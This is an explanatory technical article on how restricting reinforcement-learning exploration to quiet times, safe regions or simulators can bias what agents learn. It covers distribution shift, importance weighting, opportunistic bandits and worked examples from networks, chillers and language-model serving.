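# How Restricting When and Where Agents Explore Biases What They Learn

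## Restricted exploration and the argument that it biases learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. Researchers apply it to robots, mobile networks, online advertising and clinical trials, among many other things. In many of these settings an error costs money or hurts somebody, so the people in charge let the program experiment only where errors do little harm, such as at night, inside a safe area or in a simulator. This practice is called restricted exploration. The same people usually want to use the program in busy or dangerous conditions too, where it has had no practice. It sometimes fails in those conditions, but only when several separate things go wrong at once.

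### Agents, bandits and decision processes

The decision-making program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent observes the environment's state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Many versions of the problem shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the agent maximises the expected value of

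r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. If γ is 0.99, a reward fifteen steps away keeps about 86% of its weight.

In the simplest version, the bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with different, unknown payout rates and has to find the best one by playing them. Each pull of a lever gives the gambler a payout and a little information about that machine, but changes nothing else. In a contextual bandit, the agent also sees some information about the situation before it chooses, such as the web page on which an advertisement will appear or the features of a patient who needs treatment. Its choice still doesn't affect which page or patient comes next.

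In a Markov decision process, actions have lasting effects. The next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action (the Markov property), so a rover that drives into a crater has to plan its next move from inside the crater. Restrictions therefore limit learning more than they do in a bandit. A rover that may not cross a ridge cannot learn about anything behind it, while a bandit algorithm that may not pull a lever misses only that lever's payout. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gives the example of a rover on Mars, for which a safe spot is useful only if a safe path leads there and away again. A bandit algorithm can try any setting it has certified as safe, whatever it tried before.

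An agent has to explore because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. A gambler who gets a decent payout from the first machine and never leaves it will not find out that the next one pays double. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not look ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment. One common method, epsilon-greedy, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one occasionally. Another, R-max, assumes unexplored actions are good until data show otherwise. Neither method has a mechanism for avoiding dangerous actions.

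### Ways of restricting exploration

An agent exploring a video game can at worst lose points, but Amodei and colleagues observe that in the physical world a bad action can destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. Engineers often guard against this with a hand-written override, such as one that suspends a robot helicopter's learned policy and makes the helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. Overrides work if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, but nobody can list everything that could go wrong in a power grid. The more general alternatives restrict when the agent explores, where it explores, which actions it may take or which environment it explores in, or they eliminate exploration altogether.

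Limits on time are familiar in telecommunications, where engineers prefer to change a network while few customers are using it. In February 2024, the US carrier AT&T Mobility installed a new network element "during a routine night maintenance window", according to an investigation by the US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), quoted in Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T's February outage, impact on FirstNet*. A configuration error cut off every device on the network within three minutes. Despite the nighttime start, the outage lasted at least twelve hours and affected users in all 50 states, according to the FCC's November 2024 public notice on network reliability. People made that change, but a learning agent's nighttime experiment could disrupt daytime service in the same way.

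Regulators sometimes restrict both time and place. In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issued its first permit for paid rides in cars without a safety driver. The permit, granted to Cruise, limited the service to select streets in San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The cars could go no faster than 30 miles per hour and could not drive in heavy rain or fog.

The "place" may also be a region of the state space, the set of all states the system can be in. In what Amodei and colleagues call bounded exploration, engineers let the agent run freely inside a region they know to be safe, meaning that the agent can recover from even the worst action there, or that the action can do only limited harm. For example, a quadcopter high above the ground can try odd manoeuvres because a human or another policy has time to rescue it. In newer versions, the region grows. The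 rover of Murali and colleagues starts from a few states that its designers know to be safe, takes measurements, and adds a new state once the measurements imply, with high probability, that the state is safe and that the rover can get back from it.

Some limits apply to individual actions. A constraint rules some actions out, while a shield checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks or replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Amodei and colleagues suggest using a trusted policy to decide which actions are safe. For example, a flying agent could dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy could pull out in time. They also consider asking a human to approve actions, but note that an agent may need to try too many, too quickly, for anyone to do so.

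Restricting the environment means moving the experiments elsewhere, usually into a simulator. Amodei and colleagues propose "simulated exploration", in which the agent learns about danger in simulation and then follows a more cautious exploration policy in the real world. They expect that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) implements a version of this proposal. Its agent learns a model of its environment and explores boldly inside that model. In the real system, it tracks the safety costs so far and adds a pessimistic estimate of those still to come. If the total would reach a fixed budget, the agent switches to a conservative policy that the engineers obtained beforehand from old data or a simulator.

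Research on mobile networks shows why engineers accept these detours. *Toward Safe and Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2022) describes sudden drops in performance when an agent tries unfamiliar configurations. It also warns that a simulator may not precisely reflect the real network, so the agent still has to do some learning live, though not for long. *DRL-driven RAN Slicing Management* (2026), on dividing a network's radio capacity among services, adds that training on a live network is slow, because it takes thousands of iterations and the network reports results only every few minutes. The researchers therefore measured each of 20 possible actions on a testbed for three hours under each of two levels of load, then trained the agent on the resulting 1,440 samples.

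The strictest restriction is to allow no exploration, so that the agent learns only from logs of an earlier policy's actions. Amodei and colleagues suggest that expert demonstrations might remove the need to explore, or at least limit how far the agent strays from a sensible baseline. Logs from ordinary operations are less helpful because they hold no direct evidence about actions the earlier policy never took.

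### The argument in five premises

A network operator might want an agent to configure its cell towers but let it run tests only at night. Configuration A connects every phone to the tower with the strongest signal, while configuration B spreads the phones over several towers. At night there are few phones, so the strongest tower has room for all of them and A gives better service. The agent therefore learns to prefer A. If the operator then puts the agent in charge around the clock, A will overload a few towers on the first busy evening, and calls will drop.

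The argument that restricted exploration leads to failure generalises this story. It has five premises.

1. The restriction leaves some situations or actions unsampled. The agent has never tried A in the evening.
2. What happens there, or what is best there, differs from what the agent sampled. B is better in the evening.
3. The learner fills the gap wrongly. It carries its preference for A over from the night.
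4. Checks on the same data do not reveal the error. A looks excellent on every night in the records.
5. Deployment reaches those situations. The agent is still in charge when evening comes.

The conclusion is that the agent fails in use, without warning. The first three premises establish only that it has learned something false. Premise 4 explains why nobody finds out in time, and premise 5 explains why it matters. The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold, although the agent might still fail for some other reason.

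Premise 1 can fail even when an agent may explore only at certain hours. Wu, Guo and Liu (2017), in *Adaptive Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff for Opportunistic Bandits*, mention that an operator can send dummy traffic through a quiet network until the load resembles the peak. The agent can then sample peak-like load at three in the morning. Cruise's night-time permit limited a commercial service, but the company's cars could still gather daytime experience. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) records that Cruise also had permission to drive throughout San Francisco at any hour, either with a safety driver on board or without charging for the ride. How much stays unsampled can also depend on the algorithm. In tests on artificial grids and Martian terrain data, Murali and colleagues' method found nearly three times as many safe states as an older one, with no safety violations.

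Premise 2 requires a difference in conditions that changes the outcome of an action or changes which action is best. If the operator had built its towers with plenty of spare capacity, A would have been the better choice at every hour, and testing at night would have given the right answer for the evening. Higher stakes alone do not satisfy the premise. The CPUC reports that San Francisco's transport agencies objected to Cruise's plan to run its paid driverless service in peak hours, partly because a stalled car would then delay many more passengers. That is a good reason to worry more about the same fault at 6 p.m. than at 2 a.m., but by itself it does not show that the car behaves differently at 6 p.m.

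Whether the learner fills the gap wrongly depends on what it knows or assumes besides the data. An agent whose model includes the capacity of each tower could work out from night-time measurements that A will overload the strongest one. Murali and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the safety of the terrain cannot change with distance faster than a known rate, so a measurement at one spot gives reliable information about nearby spots. If the assumed rate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. A more modest approach is to leave the gap unfilled. The operator could have the agent keep the old configuration whenever the load exceeds anything in its tests, much as the agent of Wendl and colleagues falls back on its conservative policy. This may sacrifice some performance, but it avoids the failure that the argument predicts. Some errors are also harmless, since an agent can misjudge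 how well A will do in the evening and still be right that A beats B.

Premise 4 is plausible because people normally test a learned policy on a held-back part of the same data. If an operator collects data only at night, the test data also come from the night. The testbed study, *DRL-driven RAN Slicing Management*, split its samples at random within each combination of action and load, using 70% for training and 30% for validation. Such a split can expose an agent that has memorised noise, but not a mistake about a third level of load that the data don't include. The learner's own confidence isn't much help either. Amodei and colleagues report that a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its wrong answers. They add that many methods for correcting such a mismatch assume that only the mix of situations has changed, and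 that each situation still leads to the same outcomes. They call this assumption untestable and warn that it could let a system fail silently.

Operators do have other checks, though. After the AT&T outage, the FCC recommended, among other practices, that operators validate changes in a laboratory or other test environment that simulates both the target network and its load. Such a test uses fresh data from the condition in question, and A would probably fail it. The operator may still ignore the result, but it will have been warned before the failure.

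The last premise is the easiest to overlook, because it concerns what people do with the agent after training. If the operator hands control back to the old configuration at six every morning, the agent's mistaken preference for A does no harm. Cruise's permit worked similarly at first, since it limited the paid driverless service itself to the night. The city asked the regulator, the CPUC, to continue keeping the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, but in August 2023 the CPUC approved the service for all of San Francisco at all hours.

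## How data from quiet conditions can differ from peak conditions

An operator who tests configurations only at night ends up with a log of situations, actions and outcomes. Let x stand for the recorded situation (the load on the network, say), a for the action and y for the outcome, such as how long a customer waits. The probability of a particular entry in the log is a product of three factors:

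p(x, a, y) = p(x) · p(a | x) · p(y | x, a)

Here p(x) is how often situation x comes up, p(a | x) is how often the agent takes action a in that situation, and p(y | x, a) is how likely outcome y is after that action. Any of the three can differ between training and use.

- Covariate shift means that the mix of situations changes while the effects of each action stay the same: p_train(x) ≠ p_use(x), but p_train(y | x, a) = p_use(y | x, a). Heavy loads are more common in the evening, but a configuration has the same results at a given load at any hour.
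- Concept shift means that the effects themselves change: p_train(y | x, a) ≠ p_use(y | x, a) for some situation and action. The same configuration at the same recorded load works worse in the evening.
- Missing support means that the log could not have contained something the agent will meet. Either p_train(x) = 0 for a situation with p_use(x) > 0, or p_train(a | x) = 0 for an action that the agent will take there.

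Load varies continuously, so any exact value has probability zero. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, therefore define support through neighbourhoods: a load of 0.5 is in the support if every interval around it, however narrow, has positive probability. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) lists other fields' names for the requirement that no support be missing: "positivity" in causal inference and "support overlap" in importance sampling. Most of this literature is about prediction, where the program takes no action, so the formulas don't include the action *a*.

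Where support is missing, the data cannot settle whether there is concept shift. Chen and Xia prove that p_train(y | x) can take any value at all in such a region without contradicting the training distribution, so the average gap between it and p_use(y | x) is arbitrary too. A measure of concept shift can even come out as zero for this reason. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) splits the total difference between training and use into an exact sum,

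I(xy; t) = I(x; t) + I(y; t | x)

where t marks which of the two an entry comes from and I is mutual information, in bits. The first term on the right measures the change in the mix of situations and the second measures concept shift. But if night and evening loads never overlap, the load alone determines t. The second term is then zero, whatever happens in the evening.

Chen and Xia's own measure pairs each training situation with a nearby situation from actual use and compares the outcomes within each pair. It gives a definite number even when the two sets of situations don't overlap, but it requires outcomes from the evening, which an operator who tests only at night does not have.

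### Unrecorded variables

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the log records. Suppose the operator's log lists configurations and results but not the load. Configuration A works well at night and drops calls in the evening, so identical entries lead to different outcomes, which is concept shift. If the operator adds a column for load, A turns out to have the same effect at a given load at any hour. Only the mix of loads has changed, which is covariate shift. With u for the missing variable,

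p(y | x, a) = Σ_u p(u | x, a) · p(y | x, u, a)

The last factor can be the same day and night, but if p(u | x, a) changes, the left-hand side generally changes with it.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, produced this effect on purpose with US census data. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, leaving education out of the data. The model was correct for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. When they retrained the model with education included, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, still with no training data from Maryland. This worked because West Virginia has well-educated people too. Adding a column for load to a night-time log, however, would still leave it with no readings from busy periods.

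A hidden variable can also make a relationship appear reversed. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) simulates environments that differ in a hidden variable. Within each environment, y rises with x, but a straight line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. Methods designed for changing environments, such as invariant risk minimisation, produced similar errors. Predictions improved once the researchers added a variable that carried information about the hidden one. Similarly, an operator who cannot measure load directly might record the number of connected phones instead.

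Concept shift, a change in how outcomes depend on the recorded variables, is probably more common in operating logs than in the image collections used in much machine-learning research. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that concept shift is prevalent in tabular data because variables are missing, while in computer vision the mix of images usually changes instead, because people label the same picture consistently.

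### A queue under light and heavy load

Even if the log records everything relevant and no relationship changes, quiet data can mislead. Consider a queue with one server, random arrivals and random (exponentially distributed) service times. If λ customers arrive per minute and the server can deal with μ per minute, a customer's mean time in the system, including the service itself, is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

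Let μ be 1, so that λ equals the load, which is the share of time the server is busy. T is then 1.25 minutes at load 0.2, 2.0 minutes at load 0.5 and 10 minutes at load 0.9. An analyst has measured T only at the two lighter loads and wants to predict it at 0.9.

A straight line through the two quiet points rises by 2.5 minutes per unit of load, so it predicts 2.0 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 3.0 minutes, less than a third of the true figure. An analyst who knows the formula and lacks only the service rate does much better. The first reading gives μ = 0.2 + 1/1.25 = 1, the second gives μ = 0.5 + 1/2.0 = 1, and the formula then predicts 10 minutes. Neither prediction uses data from load 0.9, but the second uses the formula to extrapolate from the quiet readings.

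Fitting the quiet data more closely does not correct for using the wrong formula. A third reading at load 0.35 would be 1.54 minutes, where the line predicts 1.63, so precise measurements would show that the relationship is curved. The analyst might then switch to a parabola, which passes exactly through all three readings and predicts 4.1 minutes at load 0.9.

*Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) follows standard usage in calling a model class well specified if it contains the true relationship and misspecified if it does not. Training a misspecified model on restricted data biases it, because the straight line that best fits light loads differs from the one that best fits heavy loads. Taking more readings at night makes the estimate of the light-load line more precise but does not remove the bias.

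A correct model has the same best parameter in all conditions. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof. Let θ* be the true parameter and θ any rival, and score each by the average log-probability that it assigns to the outcomes. In any situation x,

E[log p_θ*(y | x)] − E[log p_θ(y | x)] = KL(p_θ* ‖ p_θ) ≥ 0

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. Since θ* scores at least as well as θ in every situation, it also scores at least as well on average over any mix of situations. In a chapter of the 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey illustrates the point with a person's risk of lung cancer given their smoking habits. A public smoking ban may change how many people smoke, but it does not change the risk for someone whose habits stay the same.

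Even the correct model loses precision. If the reading at load 0.5 is 2% too high by chance, at 2.04 minutes, the analyst calculates a service rate of 0.990 and predicts 11.1 minutes at load 0.9, which is 11% too high. Taking more readings at night reduces this error.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, work out the loss for a wide range of models. In their linear-regression example there are d inputs, which centre on zero with variance 1 in training and on α with variance σ² in use. After n training examples, the excess error in use is of the order of

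(‖α‖² + σ²d) / n

With one input and σ = 1, moving the centre by three standard deviations means the analyst needs about ten times as much data for the same accuracy. Ge and colleagues also prove that no method improves on ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the training data most probable, without adjusting for the shift.

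How much an operator can rely on this result depends on how often real models are well specified. Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models are flexible enough to be nearly well specified. Reddy and colleagues reply that this is rare in real settings because of hidden variables. Flexible models may also fail the proof's requirement that the training data determine all the parameters. A model with a separate parameter for each level of load can represent the queue exactly, but readings at 0.2 and 0.5 carry no information about its parameter for 0.9. The one-parameter formula succeeds because it uses the same parameter for quiet and peak hours, so quiet readings also inform its predictions for the peak.

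Under concept shift, even the correct formula gives wrong predictions. If tired staff work 5% more slowly in the evening, the mean time at 0.9 arrivals a minute is 1/(0.95 − 0.9) = 20 minutes, twice the predicted 10 minutes. Sending dummy customers through at the peak rate in the middle of the night would not expose the error, because the staff would still work at their night-time speed.

### Weighting situations by how often they occur in use

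An operator who has some data from busy periods, but too few, can correct for the imbalance. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that with enough data the best weight for each training example under a misspecified model is

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

A reading from a load that is nine times as common in use as in training thus counts nine times. If error(x) is the model's average error in situation x, p_train cancels:

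Σ p_train(x) · w(x) · error(x) = Σ p_use(x) · error(x)

The weighted error in training therefore equals the error in use, so a program that minimises one also minimises the other. The equation assumes no concept shift and that the operator has not selected the data by outcome, for instance by ending tests after bad results. A similar weight, applied to actions instead of situations, is used to evaluate one policy from another policy's log. Shimodaira found that equal weights are best when the model is correct.

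In the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Takafumi Kanamori and Hidetoshi Shimodaira fit a straight line to 100 noisy points from the curve y = x³ − x. The training points centre on x = 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the predictions are for points around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With unlimited data, the unweighted line would have a slope of 0.5 and the weighted line a slope of −0.73. In their experiment, the weighted line closely resembles one fitted to fresh data from around zero. It fits much of the training data badly, which is why Storkey regards weighting as a way to save computation by using a simple model locally. Similarly, a model of network delay weighted towards the evening may predict night-time delays poorly.

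Weighting also makes estimates noisier. If n independent readings have the same variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². An unweighted average would have the same variance with only

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

readings, a number known as the effective sample size. Suppose that there are 1,000 training readings, each either quiet or busy, and that 90% of the readings in use will be busy.

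| Busy share of training data | Weight of each busy reading | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 610 |
| 10% | 9 | 123 |
| 1% | 90 | 12 |
| 0% | undefined | none |

With 1% busy data, ten readings carry 90% of the total weight, and one outlier among them can distort the estimate. Kanamori and Shimodaira therefore make the weights less uneven by raising them to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). For the cubic curve, their estimate of the error under the conditions of use was lowest at a power of 0.56.

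Researchers are still working on how much to correct. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best degree of correction depends on several things, including the size of the shift, the noise, the degree of misspecification and how extreme the largest weights are. The operator usually does not know these in advance, and picking a single degree ignores that uncertainty. *TILT* (2026) fits an auxiliary component alongside the simple predictor the operator will use. In tests with deliberately misspecified neural networks, it was the most stable of the methods compared, and its advantage was clearest under large shifts.

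Another approach is to calculate the weights from fewer variables. If waiting time depends only on load, a weight based on load, weekday and weather includes variation that is irrelevant to waiting. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that weighting on a summary of x can give a lower expected error in use once the sample is large enough, even if the model is misspecified. The summary must keep everything in x that is relevant to the outcome.

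A summary chosen only to make training and use look alike can backfire. Cai and colleagues examined DANN, one such method, on satellite images, training it on images from before 2013 and testing it on those from 2016 onwards. DANN reduced the accuracy lost to a changed mix of features, but the relationship between those features and the correct labels became less stable. Overall, it did no better than ordinary training.

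The weight is undefined where p_train(x) is zero, but the software may not report a problem, because it calculates weights only for the readings it has and so never divides by zero. Suppose the training data are split equally between loads of 0.2 and 0.5, while use will be split equally between 0.5 and 0.9. Readings at 0.2 get a weight of 0 and readings at 0.5 get a weight of 1, so the program fits its model to load 0.5 alone. The average weight is 0.5 instead of 1 because the training data cover only half of the conditions of use. An operator who knows the mix of loads in use can check for this shortfall, but the common step of rescaling weights to average 1 hides it.

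Comparing the situations in the two datasets does not always reveal the gap either. In another chapter of the same book, Shai Ben-David labels the numbers between 0 and 1 according to their hundredth decimal digit. Training uses only numbers labeled 1, and deployment uses only numbers labeled 0. The rule "always answer 1" is therefore always right in training and always wrong in deployment, although the relationship between numbers and labels never changes. Both sets of numbers have the same share above any cut-off, so comparing those shares reveals no difference.

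Cai and colleagues' census experiments include both scarce and absent data. When the training set over-represented people aged 25 or younger, reweighting raised the model's accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training set contained nobody older than 25, there were no older people to reweight, so the researchers had to train a new model on additional data from all ages, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

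## When exploring only off-peak is enough

An agent that has explored only in quiet hours can still choose correctly at the peak if the best choice is the same at both times. Premise 2 of the argument then fails, even if mistakes do more harm at the peak. For example, the price of pork ranged from $0.46 to $1.28 a pound between 2014 and 2017. A pig farmer comparing two treatments should experiment when the price is low, because using the worse treatment then loses less money. Pigs respond to a treatment in the same way at any price, so the results still hold when the price recovers.

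Wu and colleagues use this example to introduce what they call opportunistic bandits. In these problems, an agent that explores only when exploration is cheap saves money and learns just as much.

### Exploring when mistakes are cheap

In an opportunistic bandit, the agent sees the current load L, a number between 0 and 1, before it chooses an option. "Load" stands for whatever scales the stakes, such as network traffic or the price of pork. Option k has a nominal reward Xₖ, and the agent receives

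actual reward = L · Xₖ

The nominal reward doesn't depend on the load, so the agent learns as much from a mistake at load 0.1 as from the same mistake at load 0.9, but it loses nine times as much reward at load 0.9. The agent's regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

A standard bandit algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), gives each option an optimistic score and picks the highest. The score is the option's average nominal reward so far, ūₖ, plus a bonus that shrinks as the number of tries Cₖ grows:

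ūₖ + √(α log t / Cₖ)

Here t is the number of the current round and α sets how much the agent explores. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, AdaUCB, makes the bonus depend on the load as well:

ūₖ + √(α (1 − L̃) log t / Cₖ)

L̃ is the load, rescaled to equal 0 at a chosen low threshold and 1 at a chosen high threshold. At low load, AdaUCB behaves like UCB. As the load rises, the bonus shrinks and the agent chooses the option with the best record more often.

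The saving is easiest to calculate when the load alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 and there are two options with fixed rewards that differ by Δ. Over T rounds, the agent tries the worse option about α log T / Δ² times. AdaUCB makes nearly all of these tries at load 0.1, where each costs 0.1Δ. UCB ignores the load and spreads them over both levels, at an average cost of 0.5Δ. The leading terms of the regret are therefore

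AdaUCB: 0.1 · α log T / Δ
UCB: 0.5 · α log T / Δ

With α = 1, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, about 1,380 tries of the worse option lose 14 units of reward under AdaUCB and 69 under UCB. Wu and colleagues prove that the AdaUCB figure is an upper bound, apart from a constant, but they only roughly estimate the UCB figure.

AdaUCB can stop exploring at high load because it learns enough from exploring at low load. In low-load rounds, the agent tries the worse option again roughly whenever that option's bonus exceeds Δ, the difference in average reward between the options, which keeps the bonus close to Δ. At load 0.9, the same bonus is only a third as large, too small to make up that difference. After an initial period, the agent therefore picks the better option in every high-load round.

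If the low load is zero, exploring in quiet rounds adds no regret, so the leading term is zero and the regret stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs. The same is true of a simple rule that takes turns among the options when the load is zero and otherwise uses the one with the best average. Once the agent has tried each of two options n times, the chance that the worse one has the higher average is at most e^(−nΔ²), by Hoeffding's inequality. These chances add up to a finite number, so on average the agent makes only a limited number of mistakes that add regret, even in an unlimited run.

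Quiet rounds have to occur. The constant part of Wu and colleagues' bound grows without limit as they become rarer, although in their simulations AdaUCB still did much better than UCB when only 5% of rounds were quiet. In a test on measurements from three US mobile networks, where the agent had to find the network that responded fastest, AdaUCB's regret was about a third of UCB's. However, the load figures came from a different operator, so the test is weak evidence on whether the fastest network stays the fastest when it is busy.

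### What has to stay the same

All these results assume that the best option is the same at every load. It is easy to make this assumption without examining it, as an example from online retail shows. Bouacida, Pande and Liu (2020), in *An Opportunistic Bandit Approach for User Interface Experimentation*, replayed three of the US retailer Target's design tests with AdaUCB. They defined load first as how much a customer had spent in the past 90 days, then as the number of visitors in a 15-minute interval. AdaUCB therefore tried uncertain designs mainly on customers who had spent little, or when few people were shopping. Its regret was 30% to 78% lower than UCB's, depending on the test and the definition of load.

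However, the calculation averages each design's click rate over all customers. If big spenders prefer a different layout from everyone else, AdaUCB will mostly learn what low spenders prefer and apply it to the big spenders it was meant to protect. Big spenders would still click occasionally, so the problem would not be obvious.

AdaUCB can choose the worse option even when the ranking is the same at every load, because it averages each option's results across all loads. Suppose option A scores 0.9 at low load and 0.5 at high load, while B scores 0.8 and 0.4, so A is better by 0.1 at both. But the agent uses A at both loads and tries B only at low load. If the two loads are equally common, A's average is about 0.7 and B's is 0.8, so the agent switches to B. It would avoid this error by comparing A and B only at similar loads. Wu and colleagues rule the problem out by assuming that nominal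 rewards are independent of load, and they leave more general relationships to future work.

In a mobile network, a configuration's performance depends on traffic, so Wu and colleagues propose adding dummy traffic to bring the total up to the peak level. The nominal reward is then the configuration's performance at peak load, whatever the real traffic is. The operator also gives the dummy traffic lower priority, so that the network serves real customers first and exploration does them little harm. A configuration that can carry only 70% of the peak load would fail the test, but if real traffic is at 20% of the peak, customers need not notice.

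In the cell-tower example, dummy traffic would make configuration A overload a few towers during the night-time test, so the agent would pick B, which spreads the phones out. Customers would get slightly worse service at night, when A would have been better, but the network would work in the evening. However, the dummy traffic has to resemble the real peak in the ways that matter. If the operator spreads it evenly over the area, it won't reproduce a crowd of phones around one tower.

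### Options that change places as load rises

No such trick is practical for a building's cooling plant. The plant's chillers cool water, which then cools the indoor air, and engineers measure the load in tons, each equal to about 3.5 kilowatts of heat. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) compared the energy use of one and two chillers at a real plant. Two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. The comparison comes from operating records, not a controlled trial, but it includes only times when the outdoor wet-bulb temperature (a measure that combines heat and humidity) was between 55°F and 60°F, so differences in the weather are unlikely to explain the reversal.

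A simple model with invented numbers produces the same pattern. Suppose each running chiller uses 50 kW regardless of load, plus an amount that grows with the square of its share of the load. For n chillers and a load of L tons, let the total be

power = 50n + 0.0005 L² / n

| Load (tons) | One chiller (kW) | Two chillers (kW) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 | 110 | one |
| 400 | 130 | 140 | one |
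| 800 | 370 | 260 | two |

An agent that explores only on nights with loads between 200 and 400 tons finds that one chiller always uses less power than two, and more nights make it more confident of this. On the first hot afternoon, when the load reaches 800 tons, it runs one chiller and uses 42% more power than it needs to. The agent can't recognize the mistake from the high reading, because power use would have risen sharply with two chillers as well. It would have to try the second chiller at that load to find out. To test that load at night, the operator would have to add 600 tons of heat, or about 2,100 kW, and then pay to remove it. Luo and colleagues set the number of chillers with hand-written rules instead of having their system learn it, mainly because each switch committed the plant for two hours.

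Similar reversals occur on the servers that run language models. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The checks use spare computing power when there are few requests, but compete with other users' requests when there are many. *Nightjar* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that speculative decoding raised throughput by 15.5% at 15 requests per second but cut it by up to 30% at high load. *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, for a model that drafts its own tokens, throughput was 1.52 times that of ordinary decoding with one request at a time, 1.05 times with 16, and 0.75 times with 32. An operator who tested speculative decoding only in quiet hours would have switched it on and slowed the service down at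 its busiest.

Li and colleagues address this problem with a bandit algorithm that learns the best draft length separately for each batch size (the number of requests the server handles together). This prevents the agent from applying a draft length learned in quiet hours to busy ones. But the agent also learns nothing about large batches from small ones, so it still has to explore at the peak.

A formula can carry more across. Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, model the time per request as

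time = C₁ / (1 − R · C₂)

where R is the number of requests per second, C₁ is the time a request would take on an idle server and C₂ measures how much each request adds to the load. The queue formula in the previous section is the special case in which C₁ and C₂ both equal 1/μ. In Kong and colleagues' measurements, speculative decoding always lowered C₁ but usually raised C₂. Suppose that it cuts C₁ by 40% and raises C₂ by 20%. It is then faster until the server reaches two thirds of its ordinary capacity, and slower beyond that.

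An agent that estimated both constants for both methods at several light loads could predict this crossover without observing it. Kong and colleagues fitted their formula to loads ranging from one request at a time to nearly saturation, so they did not test whether light loads alone are enough to make this prediction. They excluded saturation, where waiting times become erratic.

### When the agent's choices affect the load

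A farmer's experiments don't change the price of pork, but a bad choice in a queue creates a backlog, which can eliminate the quiet periods when the agent would have learned to choose better.

*Learning Algorithms for Minimizing Queue Length Regret* (Stahlbuhk, Shrader and Modiano, 2020) studies a transmitter that sends packets over one of several channels, each with an unknown success rate. When no packets are waiting, it can test channels without delaying any. If every channel is fast enough to keep up with arrivals, an agent that explores only while the queue is empty has bounded regret, as in the opportunistic bandit. If some channels are too slow, the same restriction can leave the agent stuck on one of them. Suppose a packet arrives in half of all time slots, channel 1 succeeds in 40% of its attempts and channel 2 in 80%. A few unlucky tests might make channel 1 look better. Once the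 agent relies on it, the queue grows by an average of one packet every ten slots and may never empty, in which case the agent never tests channel 2 again.

Stahlbuhk and colleagues solve this by letting the agent explore during a busy period that has lasted too long. *A Parameter-Free Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy for Queueing Bandits* (Lee and Kim, 2026) also lets the agent explore when the backlog grows too large. The agent starts each busy period with the channel that did best in the empty periods. If the busy period lasts too long or the backlog grows too large, it abandons that channel and starts a new learning process that uses only data from the current busy period. This also protects the agent when the best channel at quiet times is not the best at busy times. For a given number of channels, the excess queue length grows no faster than about the square root of the length of the longest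 busy period, even if arrivals and channel quality vary arbitrarily.

Lee and Kim's stronger guarantee, that the total excess stays limited however long the system runs, needs more favourable conditions. Channels must behave in the same random way throughout, a single best channel must be faster than arrivals, and there must be some chance of a round without arrivals. The agent must also be able to measure a channel that has nothing to send. This is possible for a transmitter, which can send an empty frame, but not for a call centre, which cannot time a clerk who has no caller.

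Sometimes the peak is the better time to learn. van Kempen, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive SED for heterogeneous load balancing*, simulate two servers with separate queues. The target rule sends each new customer to the server with the lower expected delay,

(q + 1) / μ

where q is the number of customers already at that server and μ is its service rate, which the agent has to learn. The best server can change with each arrival, so the opportunistic bandit's central assumption fails. Yet the service rates do not depend on the load. An agent that has learned them from short queues can calculate the right choice for a long queue it has never encountered.

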